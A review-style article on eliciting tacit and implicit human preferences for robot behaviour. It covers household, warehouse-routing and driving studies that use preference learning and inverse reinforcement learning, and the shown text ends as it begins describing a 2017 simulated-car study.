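# Eliciting tacit and implicit human preferences for robot behaviour

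## What tacit preferences are and why written rules miss them

A tacit preference guides a person's judgements or actions, but the person cannot fully put it into words. Such preferences cause trouble in robotics because people usually tell robots how to behave through explicit rules, written in words, in a formal language or on a map before the robot acts. These rules leave out whatever their writers cannot say. Elicitation means finding out what a person prefers, whether by asking, watching or offering choices, and researchers have tried many forms of it on warehouse robots, cars and machines for the home.

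Suppose an owner tells a household robot to clear the living-room floor, put the books on the shelf, straighten the cushions and stay off the rug. The robot follows all four instructions, but she would still say it did the job badly. It shelves the novel she had left face down on the arm of the sofa to keep her page. It dismantles a child's half-built railway because the track is on the floor. It avoids the rug by going through the kitchen, where somebody is cooking. It sets the cushions in a row, and the room now looks impersonal, though she could not say what would make it look right.

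### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." For example, people ride bicycles without being able to say how they keep their balance, and some have a quite mistaken theory of how they do it.

Polanyi explains tacit knowledge in terms of attention. A cyclist relies on many small muscular adjustments while attending to the ride, and knows them only through their combined effect. Attending to them directly spoils the performance, just as a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Recognising a face works in a similar way. Any description of an acquaintance fits millions of other people, yet we can recognise the acquaintance at a glance. The British police of the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550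 facial characteristics, but used it only as one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of Gold, a suspected accomplice, and recognised him only when shown a film of him walking about.

Polanyi extended the argument from skills to judgement, including the criticism of art and literature. Critics can find helpful maxims, but applying them still takes judgement that hasn't been put into words. "Keep the room homely" is one such maxim. The owner sees at a glance that the cushions are wrong, but a robot can't apply the maxim unless it already has something like her judgement.

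Moving from skills to preferences loses an independent test of success. A cyclist who stays upright can ride, even if the cyclist's explanation of how is wrong. There is no such test for whether the cushions are right, apart from the owner's own responses. When what she says she wants differs from what she reacts well to, a researcher has to decide which to believe.

Polanyi thought that tacit knowledge could sometimes be uncovered. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, so "cannot tell" means something closer to "cannot tell unaided". But asking people to examine their preferences can distort what they report. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with expert ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who did not. Expert agreement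 is an odd measure of taste, since a student who likes a jam that the experts rate poorly has made no mistake. More relevantly, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) observed that thinking about reasons can change the attitude itself. An interviewer who keeps asking the owner why she dislikes the cushions may therefore record an opinion that the interview produced.

### Five reasons why a rule misses

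The owner's dissatisfaction could have any of five causes, and only one of them is a tacit preference in the strict sense.

Her preference about the cushions is the tacit one, because she cannot put it into words. Preferences about timing are often tacit too. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) discusses a feeding robot called WAFFLE, which senses chewing, speech and head movement through a pair of glasses and holds back the next bite until the wearer seems ready. The 17 participants also tried a version that delivered bites at fixed intervals. That rule is easy to write, but it ignores the diner's readiness, which changes with every mouthful and every turn in the conversation. One participant said that WAFFLE "waited for some sort of cue from me", which doesn't specify what the cue was.

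The novel on the sofa, by contrast, involves an unstated preference. The owner could easily have said "leave open books where they are" but did not think of it. A good question or a checklist would bring this preference out, and a look around the house might too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of shoes neatly aligned at an entrance. Somebody took the trouble to arrange them, so a robot can infer something about what the household wants from the shoes alone.

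The railway and the detour through the kitchen went wrong because the owner did not foresee what her instructions would lead to. Jeon and colleagues give a purer example, the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot can satisfy by never moving. Engineers face the same problem when they write an objective in numbers, because it can work in every situation they tried and fail in one they never imagined. Introspection is little help here, and watching a robot follow the rule would help more.

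People can also be wrong about themselves. The owner may insist that she wants everything out of sight, then get irritated every evening when she has to hunt for the remote control. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes and are sometimes unaware that something influenced their response. Ericsson and Simon, whose 1984 defence of verbal reports appears in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, disagreed and wanted to bring such reports back "as a rich source of data" to combine with other data. The dispute is mostly about how people explain their choices, so it gives more reason to doubt the owner's explanation of why she dislikes the room than to doubt that she dislikes it.

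People may also not have a preference yet. Someone who has never lived with a robot probably has no view on whether it should keep cleaning when guests arrive, and will form one when asked. A view formed this way is a constructed preference, which is related to what Schilbach (2020) teaches economics students in *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*.

All five cases look the same to an observer, because in each one the robot followed the rule and the person is unhappy. An experiment in which people reject rule-following behaviour therefore does not by itself show that their preference was tacit, since they may never have been asked about it.

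### Behaviour as evidence

A robot can treat what the owner does as evidence of a preference she cannot state. To use that evidence, it needs a way to represent the preference, such as a reward function. This is a formula that scores each state or behaviour by how desirable it is, and the robot tries to make the score as high as it can. The simplest version uses features, which are measurable properties of a behaviour such as speed or distance to a person. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

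Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a small grid containing a rug. The features are staying off the rug, keeping dirt off it and reaching the goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the goal is worth 3 points to the owner and crossing the rug subtracts 1. A path to the goal then scores 3 if it goes round the rug and 2 if it crosses it. The robot can observe the paths but not these weights, so it has to estimate them to learn the preference.

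People do not pick the better option every time. The usual assumption is that they pick it more often than not, and more reliably when the difference is large:

P(A) = exp(βR_A) / [exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B)]

Here P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A over B, R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two options, and β measures how consistently she chooses the higher reward. Dividing top and bottom by exp(βR_A) gives 1 / [1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B))], so only the difference between the rewards matters. The rewards of the two paths differ by 1, so an owner with β = 1 chooses the path round the rug about 73% of the time, an owner with β = 3 about 95%, and an owner with β = 0 half the time.

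The robot can also use the formula in reverse, to infer the owner's preferences from her choices. Suppose it starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer going round by 1 point or going across by 1 point. If it then sees her choose the path round, and β = 1, its confidence that she prefers going round rises from 50% to 73%. Three such choices in a row, if they are independent, raise it to 95%, as does a single choice when β = 3. How much the robot should learn from one choice therefore depends heavily on β, which nobody observes directly. The robot cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards using choices alone, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

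Jeon and colleagues applied this formula to many kinds of behaviour besides answers to direct questions, and called the approach reward-rational choice. The robot's designer lists the options the person was choosing among, including any that nobody presented to her, and specifies which robot behaviour each option stands for. The probability of what she did is then the exponential of β times the reward of the corresponding behaviour, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the options.

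A pairwise comparison shows two behaviours and asks which is better, so the options are just those two. If the owner picks the path round the rug, the robot marks down every reward function that makes walking on the rug a good thing. It learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration is a recording of the person doing the task, and the options are all the paths she could have taken, many of which never reach the goal. One demonstration therefore tells the robot about the rug and about the goal as well. (Working back from behaviour to a reward function in this way is inverse reinforcement learning.)

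A correction, in which a person changes what the robot is doing while it acts, takes more interpreting. When someone pushes a robot arm, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and each push represents the robot's planned movement, smoothly bent to pass through the new position. Pressing the off switch is a choice because the person could have let the robot carry on. The state of the world also counts as a choice. If a paved path and a pristine carpet lead to the same place, people must have been avoiding the carpet, and the robot can infer that it should too, even though it never saw anybody walk.

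Putting all this behaviour on one scale lets a robot combine different kinds of evidence and work out which kind to ask for next. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best to ask for early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became better later for fine-tuning.

The weak point is the model of the person. Nobody observes which options the owner considered and rejected, so some of them have to be guessed, and a wrong guess distorts the inference. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues against the standard practice of treating β as one fixed level of noise, and proposes adjusting it so that judgements probably distorted by bias count for less. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) addresses the limited attention people give to comparing options. The data show how often people choose each option, but the aim is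 to learn which they would choose after taking in everything relevant. If an owner watches two cleaning videos and overlooks the scratched floor in one of them, her choice does not show that she is indifferent to scratches, and more answers given in the same way would not correct the error.

Someone who is still finding out what she wants has no fixed R to put into the formula. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with this by assuming that her estimate of her reward approaches the true one. Her total error grows more slowly than the number of steps, so her average error shrinks towards zero. This is a strong assumption for constructed preferences, because it requires that a true reward already existed for her to discover.

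Features also limit what a robot can learn about preferences, because it can weigh only the properties that somebody has listed or that it has learned to detect. If what bothers the owner about the cushions is not among these properties, the robot will attribute her dislike to one that is, even after a thousand comparisons. Whoever writes the list must also try to put preferences into words.

### How much a list of criteria leaves out

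Spangher, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) quantified this for writing, not for robots, in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They gathered 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements from seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements were decisions people had made independently of the study, such as upvotes, paper acceptances and prizes.

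For each task they built three predictors of what people would favour. The first used only programs that check a text, for instance by testing whether a change to code makes failing tests pass. The second added criteria in words, such as "no stumbles read aloud", and had a large language model score every text against them. (A large language model is trained on large amounts of text and can hold a conversation, summarise examples and write plans.) The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and the outcomes, and they could also give it the scores on the criteria. The "articulability gap" is what this trained model predicts beyond what the worded criteria predict.

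The scores below give the probability that a predictor ranks a text people favoured above one they did not, so guessing would score 0.5. On story upvotes, the written criteria score 0.665 and the trained model scores 0.792. The criteria therefore achieve 57% of the model's improvement over guessing (0.165 out of 0.292).

| What people judged | Programs only | Programs and worded criteria | Trained on the raw data | Share the criteria recover |
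|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of academic papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Votes on mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Upvotes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Public comments that drew an official response | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Homepage placement of news articles | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |

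Worded criteria broadly captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. On individual tasks, though, they missed as much as 26% in mathematics and 28% in coding. Humour surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be among the hardest fields to articulate. Programs did badly on jokes, but criteria about misdirection and shareability did well. Criteria also tended to miss more when more people judged (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks), and crowd votes were harder to put into words than the choices of expert juries.

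Missing criteria seem to explain only part of the gap on the story task. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at 0.668. The researchers also looked for cues that predict success but are unrelated to quality, such as the time of day of a post. Correcting for these lowered the trained model's score towards 0.73, which leaves a real gap, perhaps half its headline size. When two people read texts on which the gap was large, they could name what many had in common (clear writing, a twist, novelty) but often struggled to describe it further, which is close to what Polanyi said about maxims.

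The data are all texts and include no physical behaviour. Spangher and colleagues ruled out other explanations for the gap one at a time, but they state that it is "not shown to be tacit knowledge as a person holds it". No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an expert might have done better than the automatic search.

The biggest reservation about applying this to robots is that the gap measures preferences that many people share. The study's equation puts personal preference in the leftover term with the noise, yet personal preference is much of what a household robot has to get right. The link with the number of judges weakly suggests that one owner's wishes might be easier to state than a group's, but the study does not test that.

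### What explicit rules do well

Anybody can inspect a rule such as "Never enter the bedroom" before the robot moves and check afterwards whether the robot followed it, which isn't possible with the learned weights of a neural network. Gupta and colleagues, who argue for robots that respond to unspoken cues, acknowledge that direct commands give clarity and predictability. A robot that misreads cues needs supervision, and one of their diners reported that WAFFLE sometimes failed to notice that the diner was still chewing.

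Engineers can also enforce a rule by building it into the robot as a hard limit that holds whatever the robot has learned. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that adapting a robot to its user takes control away from its designers. This may suit a home robot, but the designers of a self-driving car might need to fix some constraints in advance. They add that if the robot's model of the person is wrong, learning can leave it with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

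People can also contest a written rule. Two flatmates can argue over a rule about the bedroom before the robot arrives. If the robot instead infers its habits from whichever flatmate is at home more, the other cannot object until the robot acts on them. Jeon and colleagues leave open how a robot should combine several people's preferences.

These advantages depend on how the rule is implemented and who applies it. *RobotValues* (2026) tested ten vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on household decisions in which human values conflict. By default, the models tended to favour safety and give privacy less weight, and prompting them to put a different value first often failed to change their choice. A rule written in a prompt is much weaker than a limit built into the robot's controls. People also apply written rules inconsistently. Spangher and colleagues cite research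 on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Peer review reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

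## Warehouse traffic rules that their authors chose to break

Some transport robots in factories and warehouses plan their own routes instead of following magnetic tape on the floor. Without traffic rules, such a robot takes the quickest route, even if that leads through a crowded walkway or the wrong way down an aisle, so someone has to draw rules on its map. In industry, trained staff usually do this. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) asked people without that training to draw the rules, then tested whether they would stick to them.

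The participants worked with a simulated robot in a facility adapted from a real floor plan, with loading docks, storage space, an assembly line, break rooms and areas with heavy foot traffic. On a map of the facility, they could draw as many or as few one-way and two-way roads, areas for the robot to avoid, and slow-driving zones as they liked. According to the instructions, the robot already avoided obstacles and could get around without any rules, so the rules were only for guiding it in a way the participant preferred.

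Once they were satisfied, they picked the better route from each of up to 20 pairs. In the first pairs, one route obeyed all their rules and the other typically saved time by breaking some. This procedure is active preference learning, in which a program uses the earlier answers to choose the next pair.

### How a choice puts a price on a rule

Wilde and colleagues gave every rule a hidden weight in seconds, equal to the time saving that would persuade the rule's author to let the robot break it. Each route's score is its travel time plus the weights of the rules it breaks. Unlike the noisy choice formula introduced earlier, their model assumes people always pick the route with the lower score.

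Suppose a participant has drawn a no-go area beside a loading dock. The robot can drive around it in 60 seconds or cut through it in 45. If the rule has weight w, breaking it adds a penalty of w seconds, so the shortcut counts as 45 + w seconds and the detour as 60. She chooses the shortcut, so 45 + w ≤ 60, and the rule is worth at most 15 seconds to her. If she had chosen the detour, the weight would be at least 15 seconds.

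Further choices narrow the range. On another trip she turns down a shortcut through the same area that would save 8 seconds, so the rule is worth at least 8 seconds to her. Then she turns down a route that would save 20 seconds by crossing the no-go area and speeding through a slow zone. The two rules' weights must therefore add up to at least 20. The no-go area's weight is at most 15, so the slow zone's is at least 5, even though she never compared two routes that differed only in speeding.

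The full calculation has one complication. The program represents the map as a network of short segments, and a weight counts once for every segment on which the route breaks the rule. If the 45-second shortcut used three segments of the no-go area, the 15 seconds would limit their combined penalty, and the weight itself could be at most 5. In general, the cost of a route P is:

C(P) = t(P) + n₁(P)w₁ + … + n_d(P)w_d

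Here t(P) is the travel time, w₁ to w_d are the weights, and n₁(P) to n_d(P) count the segments to which each weight applies. Somebody who chooses route A over route B reveals that C(A) ≤ C(B), which gives:

[n₁(A) − n₁(B)]w₁ + … + [n_d(A) − n_d(B)]w_d ≤ t(B) − t(A)

Every answer adds one inequality of this kind, and the program keeps only the combinations of weights that satisfy all of them. A two-way road needs four weights, and a one-way road needs two: a penalty for driving the wrong way and a reward, which counts as a negative penalty, for driving the right way.

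The program can stop learning once all the remaining weights produce the same routes, even if it has not found the exact weights. For example, if the only options are the 45-second shortcut and the 60-second detour, weights of 16 and 600 both send the robot round the no-go area, and the participant could not tell them apart by watching the robot.

This is a reward function with the sign reversed. Most of its features come from the participant's drawings, so the researchers do not have to guess which parts of the building matter to her. The program still cannot weigh anything she did not draw, such as the robot coming up behind people at their workstations.

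### Choosing the next pair

The program starts by treating all of the participant's rules as strict. It sets each penalty to the sum of the travel times of all segments on the map, so that no shortcut can save enough time to outweigh breaking a rule. It also makes the rewards for using roads as large as possible without giving the robot a reason to drive in circles. The resulting routes obey all the rules.

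The program then looks for the opposite extreme, which is roughly the most rule-breaking route the participant might still accept. It takes the lowest weights that the answers so far allow and plans the best route for a given trip under them. If she has already seen that route, the program tries other combinations of weights at the edges of the remaining range.

The facility has many possible trips, so the program also has to choose which one to ask about. It compares the new route for each trip with the best route so far and picks the trip on which the new one would save the most time. To keep the computation short, the program in the study considered five randomly drawn trips each round. The participant sees both routes, and the one she picks becomes the best so far for that trip. The robot can use it immediately because she has approved it. Early pairs tend to differ a lot, and later ones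 become more alike as fewer weights remain possible.

After 20 rounds, many combinations of weights usually still fit the answers, so Wilde and colleagues chose the one with the highest total. In the example above, the no-go area could be worth anything from 8 to 15 seconds, and the final specification sets it to 15. The robot then stays out of the area whenever the shortcut would save less than 15 seconds, even though the participant might have accepted a saving of 10. A rule that no comparison tested stays as strict as it was at the start. This choice is cautious because it risks wasting some time rather than sending the robot somewhere its owner did not want it.

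The method can still treat a serious prohibition as a rule the robot may break if the shortcut saves enough. Its designers meant it for rules that are not mandatory, but the program cannot determine from a drawing whether a no-go area protects people or only keeps an aisle tidy. Somebody who drew one for safety would have to refuse every shortcut through it to keep the robot out.

### What the participants accepted

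The 31 participants drew between 10 and 38 rules each, with a median of 21. Thirty of them accepted at least one alternative that broke their rules or made less use of their roads. On average, participants chose the alternative in 44% of comparisons, and they at some point gave up the route that followed all their rules on 62% of the trips they saw.

These percentages depend on which routes the program offered. It searched for large time savings, so the 44% describes how people responded to the most tempting shortcuts it could find. They would probably have accepted randomly chosen rule-breaking routes less often. Accepting one alternative in up to 20 attempts is also a low threshold. The 62% is more informative because it shows that most participants accepted alternatives on a majority of trips, not just to avoid one absurd detour.

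Wilde and colleagues measured the effect on the robot by dividing the time its trips took under the rules by the time they would take without any. The average ratio fell from 1.81 under the original rules to 1.55 under the revised ones, an improvement of 14%. A trip that would take 60 seconds without rules would therefore take about 109 seconds under the original rules and 93 under the revised ones.

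The rules originally added 81% to travel times, and after 20 comparisons they still added 55%, about two thirds of the original delay. Participants may have wanted to keep most of that delay, or the cautious choice of final weights may have kept rules that they would have relaxed if asked. The published formula adds another uncertainty because it maximises the plain sum of all the weights, including the negative weights that reward using roads. Taken literally, it makes those rewards as weak as the participants' answers allow, so some of the time saved could come from the robot leaving roads that nobody had agreed to give up.

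People who wrote more rules accepted alternatives on more trips. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.51 for the number of rules they drew and 0.60 for the number of separate weights those rules produced. This could mean that people who write many rules care less about each one. But more rules also force longer detours, which lets the program offer bigger savings, so the same person might accept more violations simply because she had drawn more rules. Before the study, the researchers had simulated three types of user, from a low-trust user with many rules of varying importance to a high-trust user with a few important ones. The real participants varied along a continuous range instead of falling into such groups.

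The revised rules were also more alike. The standard deviation of the time ratio dropped from 0.43 to 0.22. Participants whose original rules slowed the robot most gained most from the comparisons, with a correlation of −0.88 between the starting ratio and the change in it. This is partly because a ratio that starts very high has more room to fall.

The robot also became harder to predict. Wilde and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when a robot has more equally attractive ways to go at each point on the map. Entropy rose from 0.881 to 0.914 of its value in a building without rules. This matters because roads are drawn on a warehouse map partly to let people walking there know where the robot will go. The comparison screen showed each route's duration and the prohibitions it broke, but gave no measure of how predictable the robot would be to people nearby.

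In the last phase, participants drove the robot from a start to a goal and could follow or break their own rules. This could have been the study's best evidence about preferences that people act on but do not state, because it recorded what they did rather than which of two finished routes they chose. However, Wilde and colleagues do not report which routes people drove or how many rules they broke. They report only that participants rated how well they had specified the robot's behaviour about equally after all three phases, between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10, even though the comparisons had made the robot faster.

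### Misjudged consequences or missing words

Wilde and colleagues explain that participants chose to break their own rules because they had not realised what those rules would do to the robot's routes. Of the five reasons why rules fail to capture what people want, this is the failure to foresee consequences. Several pieces of evidence support this explanation, which is simpler than reading the choices as evidence of tacit preferences.

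The best evidence that people misjudge the consequences of their rules comes from a pilot study. In *Assessing user specifications for robot task planning*, Blidaru, Smith and Kulić asked eight students to draw roads and no-go zones for a similar simulated robot. One student's rules left the robot with no route from one of its starting points to one of its destinations. The student did not notice and still gave the work a high rating. The other seven sets of rules lengthened the robot's trips by 17% on average. The three students with the most efficient rules rated themselves at 7.3 out of 10, while those with the least efficient rules rated themselves at 8.8. These groups are tiny, but the student who blocked the robot's route plainly misjudged what the rules would do. In *Assessing user specifications of robot behaviour for material transport tasks*, a thesis covering both studies, Blidaru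 concluded that inexperienced users generally had difficulty writing efficient rules and assessing their own performance.

In the main study, almost half the participants wanted to change their rules while comparing routes. By then they had seen what the rules did, and they apparently knew what they would rewrite. Experience seems to have helped. Ten of the 31 had used the system once before, and none of them wrote rules that made routes as slow as the worst of the newcomers' rules did. Their rules also improved less during the comparisons, and their results showed no link between writing many rules and accepting many alternatives. One earlier session is enough to learn that a no-go area across a main aisle causes long detours, but it seems less likely to teach someone to express a preference that they could not express before. With only ten people, this is weak evidence.

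The drawing tool also limited what people could say. Participants could draw a no-go area or leave it out, but they could not enter a rule such as "Keep out of here unless the detour takes more than 15 seconds." The researchers chose not to ask for weights because they expected people to find them hard to give, so the study cannot show that people were unable to give them. Some participants ranked their rules without being asked. They explained that they had rejected a route because it broke both a minor rule and a major one, and that they would have accepted breaking the minor one alone. Since they could explain this preference, it was unstated rather than tacit.

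The exact exchange rate is more plausibly something people cannot put into words. Few of us could say how many seconds of robot time a quiet corridor is worth, but we might still choose consistently between routes. However, the participants may equally have formed that rate during the session. The screen showed travel times in seconds, which encouraged them to treat the problem as a trade between seconds and rules. None of them had to work in the building or step out of the robot's way. They might have kept more of their rules if the screen had shown no travel times, or had included a picture of the people on each route.

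The study cannot separate these explanations, because everyone went through the same procedure. A comparison group could have watched the robot drive the routes their rules produced and then edited the rules directly. If their edited rules had matched the ones learned from choices, a preview would have worked as well. Wilde and colleagues suggest a similar improvement to the interface, showing people the robot's behaviour while they are still drawing.

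Of the 31 participants, 24 belonged to the engineering faculty at the University of Waterloo, and 22 had or were working towards a graduate degree. Six had some background in robot motion or urban planning. Engineers may be quicker than most people to give up a rule when they see that it wastes time, while warehouse workers might know reasons for a rule that do not appear on any map.

Four of the 31 people gave answers that no set of weights could explain, so their behaviour did not fit the model's assumptions. There may have been others, because inconsistent people can give answers that happen to fit. These people may have made mistakes, changed their minds partway through, or cared about something the model left out. For example, someone who wants an aisle clear only on delivery days would seem inconsistent if the model did not account for deliveries.

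### Better comparisons

The warehouse program treats every answer as certain, so one careless click can permanently rule out the participant's true weights. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) addressed this in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* by giving each answer a probability of being right. They also changed how the program picks the routes to show. Suppose the program settles on route P, but route Q is best under the participant's true weights. If those weights count P as 90 seconds and Q as 60, the regret is 90/60, or 1.5. The program shows the pair of routes with the highest regret in both directions, after allowing for how plausible the weights behind each route are.

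The method works with routes because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. In a driving example, the three researchers drew 3,000 random sets of weights. Errors in the weights were spread evenly, but errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters. Much of the effort of pinning down weights therefore doesn't change what the robot does. Pairs with high regret should also be easier for people to judge, since the two routes differ a lot in cost. In simulations the method learned faster than a leading alternative, but simulated users cannot show whether real people find the questions easier.

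That alternative chooses questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights after an answer. If four sets of weights are equally likely and two favour each route, a reliable answer rules out half of them and provides one bit of information. If three favour one route, the answer provides about 0.81 bits on average, and if all four do, it provides none. The warehouse program looked for large time savings instead, so it could ask about a shortcut that the user was almost certain to accept.

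A single fixed building limits what a program can learn, however it picks its questions. If every useful shortcut through the no-go area also crosses the slow zone, people's answers show only how much the two rules matter together. Participants with a minor and a major rule ran into this problem. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) addresses it by generating environments as well as routes. Its method, CRED, samples several reward functions from the robot's current beliefs and works out what the robot should do if each one were correct, so the resulting routes reflect different possible preferences. CRED also searches for an imaginary environment in which comparing routes would be most informative. For the warehouse, that could be a floor plan with the no-go area and the slow zone on separate routes.

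Tung and colleagues tested CRED on a simple grid and on delivery routes from OpenStreetMap data, where a robot might have to balance distance, time and safety. It learned rewards better than existing methods, and those rewards carried over to other environments. A later version, *CRED* (2026), describes the procedure as a cycle in which the robot selects an environment, generates two routes there, asks which is better and updates its weights. But imaginary settings have a drawback for the preferences discussed here. A warehouse manager may know from experience that robots cause trouble at a particular corner, but she can't use that knowledge when comparing routes on an invented floor plan.

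All these methods weigh a fixed list of features. A neural network could in principle learn properties that nobody listed, but choosing informative questions for it is much harder. To calculate information gain, the program must compare many reward functions that fit the answers so far. Sampling these functions is manageable with a few dozen weights but takes a great deal of computation with the huge number of parameters in a network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents PreferenceEKF, which makes this sampling practical for neural networks. The method would suit a preference that people can recognise but cannot break down into rules.

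Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied another part of the problem, namely what people pay attention to when they answer. Their robot first learns from demonstrations. Somebody showing it how to carry a mug of coffee might carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. The robot sorts the features into those it learned well from the demonstrations, those that are still unclear, and those that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it inferred about the second, and assumes that the third hardly matters. Choosing questions by information gain then automatically concentrates them on the unclear features. The robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks her to focus on them.

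In simulation, a robot that started from this sorted knowledge outperformed the standard method by up to 30.8% when it could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, the sorting and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other.

If telling people where to look changes how much a robot learns from their answers, then displaying travel times on screen in the warehouse experiment probably affected people's choices too. Merker and colleagues direct attention on purpose and build it into their model. When the robot asks someone to focus on how close the mug comes to a person, their model treats her answer as based only on that distance. If she rejected a movement because the mug was tilting, the robot will wrongly infer that the mug came too close.

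## Drivers who want a car to drive differently from them

Unlike the warehouse participants, who had to draw rules before they could find out which ones they would break, a driver can simply drive while the car records her. This method, called learning from demonstration, seems to suit tacit preferences, because a driver who could never say how much room she leaves behind the car in front still leaves it every time she drives. It relies on the assumption that she would want a self-driving car to leave the same amount. Many researchers have taken this for granted, but those who tested it disagree about whether it is true.

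### From recorded driving to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a driver's reward function from recordings of her driving, and the car works out its own actions from that. A car that copied her actions directly would have little guidance in situations missing from the recordings. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the method well suited to tasks that people perform easily but would struggle to write a reward function for, such as walking or driving. Manufacturers can also collect recordings cheaply from their customers' cars.

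The reward is a weighted sum of features, as it was for the rug:

r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

Here s is the situation on the road, a is what the driver does, φ₁ to φ_d are features such as speed or distance to the car ahead, and θ₁ to θ_d are the weights the program has to find. The program adds up each feature over a whole trip and averages the totals over many trips. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, two ways of driving with the same average totals earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. A car that matches the driver's averages therefore drives as well by her standards as she does, even if the program finds the wrong weights.

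Matching the averages still leaves a lot open. A driver who follows at 1.5 seconds on average might hold that gap steadily or alternate between one second and two. Researchers often settle this with the maximum causal entropy principle, which Ziebart introduced. It concerns policies, which give the probability of each action in each situation. Among all the policies that match the driver's averages, the principle picks the most random one:

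maximise E_π[−Σ γᵗ log π(a_t | s_t)]

subject to E_π[Σ γᵗ φ(s_t, a_t)] = E_driver[Σ γᵗ φ(s_t, a_t)]

In these lines π is the policy, E is an average over trips, the sums run over the moments t of a trip, and γ is a number no larger than 1 that can make later moments count for less. The quantity in the first line is the causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable the policy's actions are. Choosing the most unpredictable policy avoids assuming anything about the driver that the recordings do not support. Researchers still use the principle. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to large populations of interacting agents and calls the result "the least biased explanation of the data".

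"Causal" entropy at each moment depends only on what the driver could know by then. Gleave and Toyer show that ordinary entropy, calculated over whole trips, favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose a driver overtakes before a blind bend and meets no oncoming traffic. A model based on ordinary entropy can treat the empty road as part of her choice, and so underestimate how much she likes risk or reproduce risks she would not take.

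The policy that solves the problem has this form:

π(a | s) = exp[Q(s, a) − V(s)]

Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Here θ·φ is the weighted sum above, and s′ is the next situation. Q measures how good an action is, including what it leads to, and V measures how good the situation is overall. For a single choice between two options, the formula is the same as the one for the owner choosing a path round the rug, with β set to 1. The modelled driver therefore usually takes the better action, but not always.

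To find the weights, the program starts with a guess, works out the policy, calculates that policy's average features and makes a correction:

θ ← θ + α × (driver's average features − model's average features)

The number α sets the step size. If the modelled driver stays further back than the real one, the weight on distance goes down. The program repeats the cycle until the averages match, and the final weights are also the ones that make the recorded driving most probable.

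In an invented example, a driver can follow the car ahead at a gap of one, two or three seconds. The gap is the only feature, each choice is independent of the others, and the gap in her recordings averages 1.5 seconds. With a weight of 0, the model picks all three gaps equally often and averages 2 seconds. That is half a second longer than her average, so with α = 1 the weight drops to −0.5 and the model's average drops to 1.68 seconds. The next step lowers the weight to −0.68 and the average to 1.58 seconds. The weight eventually settles at about −0.83, where the model picks the one-second gap 62% of the time and averages 1.5 seconds. The learned reward therefore implies that she dislikes every extra second of distance.

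Gleave and Toyer point out that many reward functions can explain the same driving. Some differences between these functions never change what the car should do. Others matter only in situations the recordings leave out, such as an icy road, and more varied recordings would help with those. But the model treats a driver's departures from her best action as random mistakes, so if she habitually drives in a way she would dislike as a passenger, the program will count the habit as a preference.

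### Riding in a copy of one's own driving

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested the assumption by having people ride in a simulated autonomous car that replayed their own driving. Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile simulated track that included 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway and turning at traffic lights. They returned at a later date to ride through six of these tasks, which the researchers had combined into four, two on the expressway and two in the city. The car performed each of the four in four styles: the participant's own recorded driving, a different participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded themselves.

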